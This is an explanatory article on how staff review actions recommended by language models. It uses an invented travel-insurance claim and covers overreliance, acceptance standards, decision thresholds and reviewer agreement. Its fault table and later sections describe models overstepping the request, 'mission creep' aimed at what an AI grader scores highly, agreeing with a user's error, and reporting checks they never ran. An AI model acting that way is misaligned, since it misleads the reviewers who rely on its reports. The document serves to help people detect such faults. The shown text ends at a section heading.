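# How staff judge whether actions recommended by a language model are acceptable

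## The job of reviewing a model's recommendations

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing. It can then produce answers, summaries, program code and commands for other software in the same way. Many employers have connected such models to the systems their staff work in, so the output is often a proposal to act, such as to treat a diagnosed condition, pay a claim or run a command. A *recommended action* is a specific step that a model proposes and a person may approve, change or reject. The *reviewer* is the staff member who decides whether it goes ahead.

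Few people who review a model's recommendations have "reviewer" in their job title. A doctor may review a suggested diagnosis and a draft prescription, a software developer a proposed code change, a security analyst a proposal to cut a suspicious laptop off from the network, and a customer-service agent a drafted apology that includes a refund. Newspaper editors began doing this work early. In September 2023, Norway's largest paper, VG, published a machine-written summary that said someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. A photographer had actually taken pictures of him posing as a Viking, and the model got one word wrong. Trattner (2026) describes the error in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* and says that an editor now reads every summary before publication at the papers he works with.

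Trattner also counts IKEA's call-centre staff as checkers because they take the calls that the company's bot could not resolve. This stretches the idea somewhat, since those employees have to work out the case themselves, while a reviewer decides whether to approve a finished proposal.

It is hard to say how many people review a model's recommendations at work. *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees from February 2026, in which half said they use AI at work in some form and 28% said they use it daily or weekly. But these figures cover everything from tidying up an email to approving a payment.

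### An invented insurance claim

The following case is invented. A claims handler at a travel insurer opens a claim from a customer who cancelled a holiday when her father went into hospital. The insurer's software has already passed the claim form, the attachments and the policy through a language model, and the handler sees the result:

- a case summary, five lines long;
- a quotation from clause 4.2 of the policy, which covers non-refundable costs when a close relative falls seriously ill;
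- the recommendation "pay £1,200 and close".

The handler can approve, change or reject the recommendation using the buttons below it. The handler can open the original documents with one click, but doesn't have to. If the handler approves, the money goes out that afternoon.

Whether the handler should approve the recommendation depends on the *acceptance standard*, the written or unwritten conditions a recommended action must meet. Here the conditions might be that the illness is real, that the policy covers it, and that the customer's loss was £1,200. There are four possible outcomes, because the handler can give or withhold approval whether or not the recommendation meets the standard.

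| | Handler approves | Handler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation meets the standard** | *Right approval.* The customer gets the £1,200 the insurer owes her. | *Wrong rejection.* The handler doubts a genuine hospital letter, and the customer waits for money she is due. |
| **Recommendation fails the standard** | *Wrong approval.* The airline had already refunded £400, and the insurer pays that sum a second time. | *Right rejection.* The handler finds the airline's refund notice among the attachments and stops the payment. |

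Changing a recommendation counts as rejecting it in the form the model proposed. A handler who finds the refund and cuts the payment to £800 has rightly rejected the recommendation and corrected it in the same step. Many real cases are like this one, where the illness was genuine and the clause was correct but the sum was wrong.

"Approval" means accepting the model's recommendation, which is easy to forget when the recommendation is a payment. If the model had recommended refusing the claim, a wrong approval would have left the customer with nothing. The handler is also more likely to hear about a wrong refusal, because the customer will probably complain. A customer who received £400 too much may well say nothing, so the handler goes on believing that the decision was sound.

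Two rates describe a reviewer's accuracy over many cases. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty recommendations that the reviewer flags as faulty, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer flags as faulty. If ten of 100 recommendations are faulty, and the reviewer flags seven of those ten and nine of the 90 sound ones, the catch rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flagged every recommendation would catch every fault, so researchers use formulas that include both.

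### Overreliance, its opposite and automation bias

*Overreliance* means following a model's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review several decades of work on the idea and treat it as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. In one of their examples, a programmer over-relies on a model by accepting code with a security hole, whatever the programmer thinks of the tool. In another, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. Many researchers also use the word for giving a model a task that it should not have been given. The first meaning is the relevant one for a reviewer, who receives the recommendation after someone else has chosen to use the model.

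The opposite failure is *underreliance*, which means ignoring good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to people overrating their own ability, or distrusting machines because of past errors or discomfort. In the insurance case, underreliance leads to wrong rejections, which delay payments and make the handler do work twice.

Trust is a state of mind, and it only partly governs what people do. A handler with forty claims to clear before five o'clock may approve a recommendation they half doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system. Surveys of trust are therefore an incomplete guide to behaviour. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI. Among executives, 32.8% said they trust AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of managers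 but only 16.3% of individual contributors, the staff who manage nobody. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, points out that Charter measured executives' reported trust but did not establish whether they follow AI's advice on consequential decisions.

Everyday speech blurs the terms further. In a survey of 2,500 people by the software company GoTo and the research agency Workplace Intelligence, half of workers and 62% of Gen Z workers called themselves over-reliant on AI (Fortune, 2026). They seem to mean that they lean on the tool a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues call this *overdependence*, a lasting pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Someone could depend on a model all day without over-relying on it in the strict sense, if it were right each time.

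*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. It is one of several explanations of overreliance, and it takes two forms, both of which experimenters have produced in the laboratory. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the handler pays £1,200 because the screen shows "pay £1,200", without opening the airline's refund notice in the attachments. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the insurer's software normally displays a warning when a customer has already claimed for the same trip, but one day the warning fails to appear. The handler, who in earlier years would have routinely searched for previous claims, does not search. Everything on the screen may be accurate, but the handler has mistakenly treated the absence of a warning as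 evidence that previous claims were checked.

### Judging one case without an answer key

Reviewing a model's recommendations is different from testing the model before deployment, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers and buyers test a model on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and count how many it gets right. The score describes the model's average performance on those tasks. Suppose the insurer ran such a test on past claims and 96% of the recommendations met the acceptance standard. The handler could infer that the next recommendation is probably acceptable, but could not tell from the score whether it is one of the 4% that are not. The test was also possible only because staff had already settled the past claims, and a new claim has no settled answer to compare the recommendation with.

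The insurer cannot work out from the benchmark score alone how many faulty payments will go out, because that also depends on how many errors the handlers catch when they review the recommendations. At 50,000 claims a year, a model that is right 96% of the time makes 2,000 faulty recommendations. If the handlers catch half of them, 1,000 still get through. A better model would make fewer faulty recommendations, but it would not by itself increase the share that handlers catch.

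The missing answer key also makes it hard to know when to stop checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who writes that people generally know when something they are creating is done, or at least good enough, but that "when to stop verification is less obvious." The worker has to choose what to check, and how, without knowing whether there is an error to find. A handler who has opened the hospital letter and found it genuine could go on to check the booking invoice, the airline's correspondence and the policy's exclusions, and the screen would never show that the claim has no problems.

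### How much checking workers do

Survey results vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. The questions also tend to cover AI output in general, including drafts and code, so the results are only indirect evidence about approval decisions.

The most direct survey question about checking AI output is in Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*. Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, polled 1,012 employed US adults through the survey platform Pollfish in December 2025. Forty per cent said they review AI output every time before using it, 25% said most of the time, 17% said only when something seems off, and 18% said they usually trust it as it is. The company adds the last two groups to get its headline figure of 35% who rarely or only occasionally check. However, 59% of those polled said they had not used AI tools for work, and Resume Now does not state whether they answered the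 question about checking. If they did, most of the answers may describe what people imagine they would do, and if they didn't, the percentages are based on only about 400 respondents.

Software developers have a stronger professional habit of review. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers worldwide who had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, ran the survey in October 2025. Developers rated their agreement with a statement that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (recording the change in the project's history), but did not report how often they check. 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. Three-quarters therefore at least lean towards saying they always check. The report's headline, that only 48% always check, counts only those who completely agreed, so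 it makes checking look less common than the full answers suggest. Sonar's other well-known figure, that 96% do not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct, likewise includes everyone who did not completely agree that they trust it. Reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's for 38% of the developers, and less for 27%.

The most favorable figure comes from Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), in which 86% of respondents said they treat AI output as a starting point and stay responsible for the thinking. The research firm Edelman Data x Intelligence surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, in ten markets, between February and April 2026. Microsoft sells AI tools for the office, and few people would want to deny the statement. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, from a 2025 study with the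 accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, reports that 66% of employees have used AI output in their work without evaluating it and that 56% have made mistakes because of AI. A worker could truthfully report both staying responsible for the thinking and using output without evaluating it, since Microsoft asked about a general stance and the Melbourne researchers asked about ever having lapsed.

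Trattner writes that 77% of American workers now review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. The figure comes from Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), for which that business website surveyed 2,078 employed US adults through the online panel Prolific in April 2026. Founder Reports asked about a coworker's output, and 77% said they review it more carefully when they know the coworker used AI, including 36% who said "much more carefully". People may well be stricter with a colleague's AI-written report than with a recommendation they get directly from a model. Respondents had some reason to be strict, since 45% had fixed or redone a colleague's work that they thought relied too heavily on AI, as had 57% of those at manager level or above. But the sample probably over-represents keen users, since 89% had used AI for work, compared with half of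 all employees in Gallup's data.

Resume Now's 40% and Sonar's 48% are the closest thing to an estimate of how many people check every time. Both probably overstate how many actually do, because people tend to exaggerate habits they believe they should have, and "checking" can mean anything from opening the source documents to glancing down the page.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* analysed conversations with the company's model Claude, nearly 10,000 of them from January 2026 according to The Decoder. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a piece of code. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. The differences are small, and chat logs are incomplete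 because they don't show whether a user ran the code or looked up the source elsewhere. If the pattern does hold outside the chat window, it is a concern for reviewers, because recommended actions nearly always reach them in finished form.

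## Deciding what counts as acceptable

A handler looking at the recommendation "pay £1,200 and close" needs some idea of what a good payment would be. In most workplaces, a manual covers part of this and experienced staff know the rest. Breaking the acceptance standard into six conditions helps because a recommendation can meet five of them and the handler should still stop it.

### Six conditions

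The recommendation has to be *true to the facts*. The hospital letter must exist, the invoice must come to £1,200, and clause 4.2 must read as the model quoted it. Attributing a fact to the wrong person is also an error. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, a program that turns audio of a medical appointment into entries in the patient's chart. One clinician reported that when a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems, the program recorded them as hers.

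A recommended action has to be *fitted to this case*, since advice can be right in general and wrong here. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted for Japan part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with criteria that doctors wrote for marking a model's reply. An emergency number of 191 or 192 had to become 119, and American blood-pressure stages had to become Japanese ones. Marking against criteria that had been translated but not adapted changed the verdict on 17.7% of the criteria the team had modified, while repeating the marking changed 7.3%. Similarly, an insurer's model could correctly quote this year's policy to a customer who bought last year's.

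An action is *within the request* if it does what someone asked for and no more. If the model is asked to assess the claim and also proposes cancelling the customer's annual cover, the cancellation is outside the request, even though it might be sensible.

The action must be *allowed by policy and law*, including the rules on who may approve it. If the handler's limit is £1,000, the £1,200 payment is correct but unauthorised. Studying the hospital letter more closely won't change that, so the handler has to pass the payment to someone with the authority to approve it. A course page from Aalto University, *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, describes the difference as "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority."

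The action must also be *complete*. If the customer claimed for airport parking as well, "pay £1,200 and close" would leave that part of her claim unanswered.

The last condition is that the action must be *tolerable if it proves wrong*, which depends on how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo it. An insurer may be able to recover an overpayment, but it can't recall an email that sent a customer's medical details to a stranger. Aalto University suggests also considering whether the task needs domain judgement or accountability, and whether it affects someone's rights, safety or opportunities. Developers weigh similar things when they decide which commands an agent may run without permission.

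HealthBench sorts its criteria into accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality. The first four match conditions described above. It has no category for permission, presumably because it grades answers, which nobody has to authorise. It accounts for harm only through the points each criterion adds or subtracts.

An imperfect recommendation can still be acceptable. If the case summary puts the father's admission a day late, but both dates fall within the period of cover, the customer is owed the same £1,200. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) quotes a practitioner who separated criteria where "you can be okay with failing" from those where "this must absolutely pass". A written standard is much more useful if it marks which criteria must pass, such as naming the right payee, and which can fail, such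 as writing a graceful summary.

### How sure the reviewer has to be

The handler will rarely be certain that all the conditions hold, but can use a short calculation to work out how much doubt is acceptable, based on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong approval and *D* the loss from a wrong rejection. Approving costs *L* whenever the recommendation is wrong, so its expected loss is *pL*. Rejecting costs *D* whenever the recommendation was right, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. Approval is the cheaper choice when

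*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to *p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose a wrong approval loses the insurer the whole £1,200, and a wrong rejection costs £40 in staff time and apologies. The handler should approve only if the chance that approving is wrong is below 40 / 1,240, or about 3.2%.

Doctors have had this rule for almost 50 years. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to find how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. That probability varies widely with the harm a wrong decision could do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

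The weak point is that nobody has an agreed figure for the harm of a frightened customer or a damaged reputation. Nixon and colleagues instead start from the probability and work out how many times worse one mistake would have to be than the other to change the decision. If *p* is 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the recommendation is right, so a reviewer should approve it only if a wrong approval is less than 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Most people can make a sensible judgement about that ratio without putting a figure on either mistake. In the handler's case, a wrong approval costs £1,200 and a wrong rejection costs £40. The ratio is 30, so the handler should not approve as things stand.

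### When a check is worth its cost

The handler can also look before deciding. Suppose a check takes £6 of the handler's time, with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the handler then rejects whatever the check flags and approves the rest. With *p* at 5%, the expected losses per claim are:

| What the handler does | Working | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every claim unchecked | 5% × £1,200 | £60.00 |
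| Rejects every claim unchecked | 95% × £40 | £38.00 |
| Checks every claim | £6 + (5% × 30% × £1,200) + (95% × 10% × £40) | £27.80 |

Checking is clearly the cheapest option here, even though it misses three faults in ten, but this holds only over a certain range of *p*. At these costs, approving unchecked becomes cheaper once *p* falls below about 1.2%, because there are too few faults to justify the £6 check. Above about 7.6%, it is cheaper to send everything back. The single threshold of 3.2% is therefore replaced by two, and checking is cheapest between them. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a similar rule in medicine, in which a doctor moves from leaving the patient untreated to ordering a test to starting treatment as the disease becomes more probable. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that the same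 three-way rule is optimal when a quick automatic score decides which of a model's answers need a more demanding check, provided the score is a calibrated probability.

The table rests on some generous assumptions. It treats a correct rejection as costing nothing, although somebody still has to work out what to pay the customer. Adding £20 for that work raises the second figure to £39 and the third to £28.50, which doesn't change the conclusion. The assumption that every fault loses the full £1,200 matters more. If the typical fault is a £400 refund that the airline has already made, the approval threshold rises from 3.2% to 9.1%. Rejecting every claim would also soon cost more than £40 per claim, because it would anger customers and draw the regulator's attention.

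In 1,000 claims, the check would flag 35 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so nearly three in four flags would be false alarms. These are tolerable at £40 each. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for false citations, similarly concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile mainly where faults are common or where a person afterwards weeds out the false alarms.

The hardest number to find is *p*. The insurer's test on past claims gave an error rate of 4%, but that is an average. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a score which gives every case the average doesn't help tell cases apart, even though it is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out right. A useful score must also be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1. Human estimates are not obviously better. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners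 worked through four clinical scenarios and widely overestimated the chance of disease.

For this reason the formula probably works better for setting policy than for deciding a single claim. A team with enough staff can audit past decisions, estimate *p* for each type of claim, and decide which types to check before approval.

### Writing the standard from real cases

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teams can draft one from the policy manual, but a manual rarely covers the mistakes models make, so the better-documented methods start from real model outputs.

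Shah and colleagues had twenty clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases, most of them from real appointments. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of Hyperscribe's notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria for what the note should contain and confirmed that the best note scored higher than the worst. A second clinician did the same independently. Clinicians said a case typically took 18 minutes, and the work took 919 hours in total, including training.

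Picking the best and worst notes first helps because the writer then has to say what makes them different. It can also lead the writer to invent differences. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without a difference" when the notes were much alike.

These rubrics were for testing the software, and each covered one case, whereas a reviewer needs a standard that also works for later cases. The clinicians' difficulties are still relevant because they found treatment plans, the part of a note closest to a recommended action, especially hard to reduce to criteria. These plans included changes of medication, follow-up appointments and orders for scans.

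A team that already has a rubric can refine it instead of starting again. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a method in which experts comment freely on real outputs and a language model matches their comments to the existing criteria. The model keeps each criterion or strengthens its wording, and adds a new one only when the comments raise something the existing criteria don't cover. This should keep the list from growing with every complaint. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that including short, concrete examples in the criteria improved agreement between human and model graders by 3–4% on pass-or-fail marking, while letting a language model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15–20%. A handler is therefore likely to find "Proof of illness, such as a dated hospital letter" more useful than a paragraph on what makes evidence adequate.

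### Why the criteria keep changing

A rubric needs revising after it is first written, because people change their minds about what is acceptable as they read outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for marking model outputs on a task that involved extracting names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output containing something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

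The researchers call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The researchers think more time might not solve the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. Some later tools therefore derive criteria from grades people have already given. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which builds scoring rules by comparing scored cases and finding what distinguishes those with different scores.

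It is less clear whether drift improves the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and then gave less attention to some of their earlier themes. The paper raises the possibility that they were just reacting to the particular examples they saw.

A claims handler who requires a letter "from a hospital" should widen the rule after receiving a genuine letter from a hospice, because the letter shows that the rule was too narrow. But a handler who stops requiring dates on letters because the model keeps recommending payment without them has lowered the standard to suit the model. Changing "all proper nouns" to "most" looks uncomfortably like the second case, though it may have been reasonable for that task. A fair test of any change is whether the team can justify it without mentioning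 how often the model breaks the old rule.

People can score the same item differently on different occasions even when their criteria haven't changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The consistency of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. An individual's score had to move by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to count confidently as a real change of opinion. Participants gave stable weight to criteria such as originality and clarity, but varied in how strictly they applied them. Rating early research ideas is harder than reading a hospital letter, so claims handlers may well be more consistent.

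In the same study, a repeated idea showed how far the ratings had moved, and a team could likewise slip a few old cases back into the queue to check its own ratings. When the team changes a criterion, it should also re-grade some earlier cases. Both checks take experts' time and patience. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design criteria, partly because they knew little about AI.

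### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If two handlers apply the same standard, they should mostly reach the same decisions. Counting how often they agree overstates their success, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree often by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two handlers review the same 100 claims:

| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A approves** | 70 | 10 |
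| **A rejects** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 claims, so the observed agreement *P*ₒ is 0.80. Each approves 80% of the claims. If they decided independently at that rate, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which gives a chance agreement *P*ₑ of 0.68. Then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The handlers achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is much less impressive than 80%.

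When faults are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on most cases. If the handlers both approve 94 of 100 claims and each reject a different three of the other six, they agree 94% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between a model judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. Such a result means that the sample contains too few faults to show whether the reviewers would recognise the same ones, so it doesn't prove that they are careless.

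Results from Hisada and colleagues show why raw percentage agreement misleads. Pairs of doctors who reviewed the Japanese criteria agreed on 93.7% of them, but nearly all of that agreement came from both doctors passing the criterion. Their agreement on whether a model's replies met the criteria is better evidence of a shared standard, although it was only 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) stresses. For example, two handlers who never open the attachments could agree on every claim. A team can also improve agreement without improving judgement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

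When reviewers disagree, the reason may be that the file is incomplete or ambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient markers were not the main problem. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, against 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain but the information was adequate, the figure was almost the same, at 13.4%. This surprising result is encouraging, because a team can ask for a missing document more easily than it can settle a medical controversy. But supplying the missing information would not remove most disagreement, because its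 absence explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest remains unexplained.

### When there is no known right answer

Some recommendations have no single correct answer. Suppose a customer's father fell ill the day after her cover ended, and the model recommends a £300 goodwill payment. The handler can check the dates and the authority to pay, but no later event will show whether £300 was right. Teams often merge several people's ratings of such cases into one official answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that this is misleading when more than one rating is defensible. An acceptance standard for goodwill payments might instead set a range of acceptable sums and require a reason that the handler could give to the next customer who asks.

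A different approach is to find out how easily the recommendation changes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, use *epistemic warrant* to mean the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. They estimate it by questioning a model repeatedly about a choice between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students:

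- Repeat the question unchanged, then reword it or swap the order of the options. If the model's preference changes, the recommendation has *no warrant*.
- Narrow the question, for instance to engineering students. A change here means *conditional warrant*, so the answer depends on a detail the user hasn't given.
- Broaden the question or move it to a related group, such as high-school students. A change here leaves *basic warrant*, which is enough for the original question but not beyond it.
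- A preference that survives everything has *strong warrant*.

The researchers tried this on 100 everyday questions with seven models. Depending on the model, 25 to 81 of the recommendations had no warrant. Recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be ones people also agreed on. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.59 for six models, and weak and statistically insignificant for the seventh. The procedure also revealed inconsistencies that the models' stated confidence did not. For example, two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but changed their preference when the researchers repeated or rephrased the question.

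Agreement among members of the public is a weak test of a recommendation, however, and choosing between a laptop and a tablet is very different from settling a claim. On a separate set of 40 questions that experts had sorted or checked in advance, the best model's results matched the expected category only 60% of the time. More seriously, as Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge, a model with a fixed prejudice would give the same answer every time, and that answer would count as strongly warranted.

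The conditional result is probably the most useful to a reviewer, because it identifies a fact to check. If the model recommends the £300 payment for a customer of ten years but not for a new one, the handler should look up how long the customer has held a policy. Vardi and Sedoc leave it to the organisation to decide whether to act, since the same result may be enough to justify a cheap, reversible step but not a serious one. The handler might reasonably pay the £300 after that one check. But a person would need to examine the case in full before refusing a customer an emergency flight home, however consistently the model recommended refusal.

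## The faults reviewers look for

An acceptance standard describes a good recommendation. It also helps reviewers to know how models usually go wrong, because they need different evidence to detect each kind of fault. The table lists eight kinds, with invented examples from the travel claim.

| Fault | What the handler might see | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or reference | The summary cites a consultant's letter that nobody sent | A search of the attachments for the letter |
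| Real source misread or out of date | The invoice total is £1,020, but the summary gives £1,200 | The invoice itself, and its date |
| False precision | "Risk of fraud: 3.7%" | The data and calculation behind the figure, if there are any |
| Sound general advice, wrong for this case | "Travel policies cover a parent's illness", though this one excludes illnesses the father already had | The customer's own policy and the date of the father's diagnosis |
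| Missing step | A correct summary, but no check for an airline refund | Knowledge of how the insurer settles a claim |
| Action beyond the request | The handler asked for an assessment, and the model has also emailed the hospital | The original request, compared with the list of actions |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | The handler's note wrongly says there is no excess (the part of a loss the customer bears), and the model deducts nothing | A source other than the person who made the mistake |
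| Report that misdescribes the work | "Checked for earlier claims: none found", when the model ran no search | The log of what the model did |

The categories overlap. A model that reports a search it never ran has also missed a step, for example.

### Invented facts and references

A language model writes a legal citation by producing likely fragments one after another. Because citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, page and year, a model can produce a realistic citation for a case that never existed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in which a federal court in Delaware found authorities that AI had made up. The magistrate judge ruled that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the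 last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

An invented citation is easy to expose by searching for the case in a legal database. Invented facts take more work to expose. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT made up. A reader may have to go through the whole trial transcript to show that a witness never said something.

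These faults do harm once somebody acts on them, for example by filing a document in court. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a penalty after a lawyer submitted filings with false AI-generated citations. The judge also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look for such errors, but they may be relying on a model too. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

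False precision is a milder kind of invention. When a risk score is needed, the model can supply a figure such as 3.7% without having calculated anything. Vardi and Sedoc found that stated confidence can mislead in the same way. If nobody can produce the calculation, the handler should treat the figure as a guess.

### Real sources, misread or out of date

The VG summary that said Erling Haaland had been shot was based on a genuine article. Norwegian papers put these summaries at the top of the article, so the text that exposed the error was directly below it. Trattner recounts that the sports editor later apologised and insisted that VG had not meant to announce the footballer's death. The same mistake is easy to make in English, where "shot" can also mean "photographed". Euronews (2026), describing what seems to be the same photo session, wrote that David Yarrow "shot Haaland alone, waist-deep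 in an Oslo fjord". Most people would read that correctly without noticing the ambiguity.

Models also misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest skills, though people found both easy. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. A handler who concentrates on what they would find difficult may therefore check the wrong things, and probably gives too little scrutiny to a model's reading of something like a photographed receipt.

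In 40% of the failures, the answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element. An invoice total that is nearly right won't look odd, so the handler has to compare the figures.

A model can also correctly interpret a source that is out of date. Its training text stops at some date, and a company's files often hold old versions of a policy beside the current one. Once the model has paraphrased a clause, the wording doesn't show how old the clause is. The handler has to find the original and check which version applied when the customer bought her cover.

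### True statements and a wrong action

Some recommendations contain no false statements but are still wrong for the case. Models tend to answer the familiar version of a question. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the detail that had changed. For example, a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had altered its key condition. A model can make the same mistake with an unusual insurance claim that differs from hundreds of ordinary ones in only one clause.

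A model that accepts a false premise can also end up agreeing with the user's own mistake. It builds its answer on the request, and training that rewards answers people like can reward agreement. This fault is harder to catch when the reviewer wrote the request. If the handler wrote that there is no excess and the model's calculation matches, the match can feel like a second opinion, although both figures rest on the same note. Checking the policy document would show whether there is an excess.

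Actions that go beyond the request can look like diligence. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls "mission creep" common and links it to the model's skill at pursuing whatever an AI grader would score highly. This is one commentator's opinion and doesn't include a measured rate. The handler can compare the request with the list of actions and ask who wanted each one, but some harm is visible only when several innocent-looking steps are considered together.

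### Why omissions are hard to see

Suppose the father was in hospital, clause 4.2 covers his illness, and the invoice comes to £1,200. The handler could open every source, confirm every sentence of the summary and still approve an overpayment, because the summary doesn't mention the £400 that the airline has refunded. This kind of check can miss omissions because it covers only the sentences in the summary.

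The handler will notice the gap only if they know that airlines sometimes refund cancelled flights, and that someone should look for a refund before the insurer pays. This knowledge comes from the claims process and isn't on the page. A new employee can look up a citation about as well as an expert can, but won't notice a missing step they have never heard of. A neat summary makes the omission even harder to notice because it looks complete.

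A newer model can leave out more than an older one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts.

### Reports that misdescribe the work

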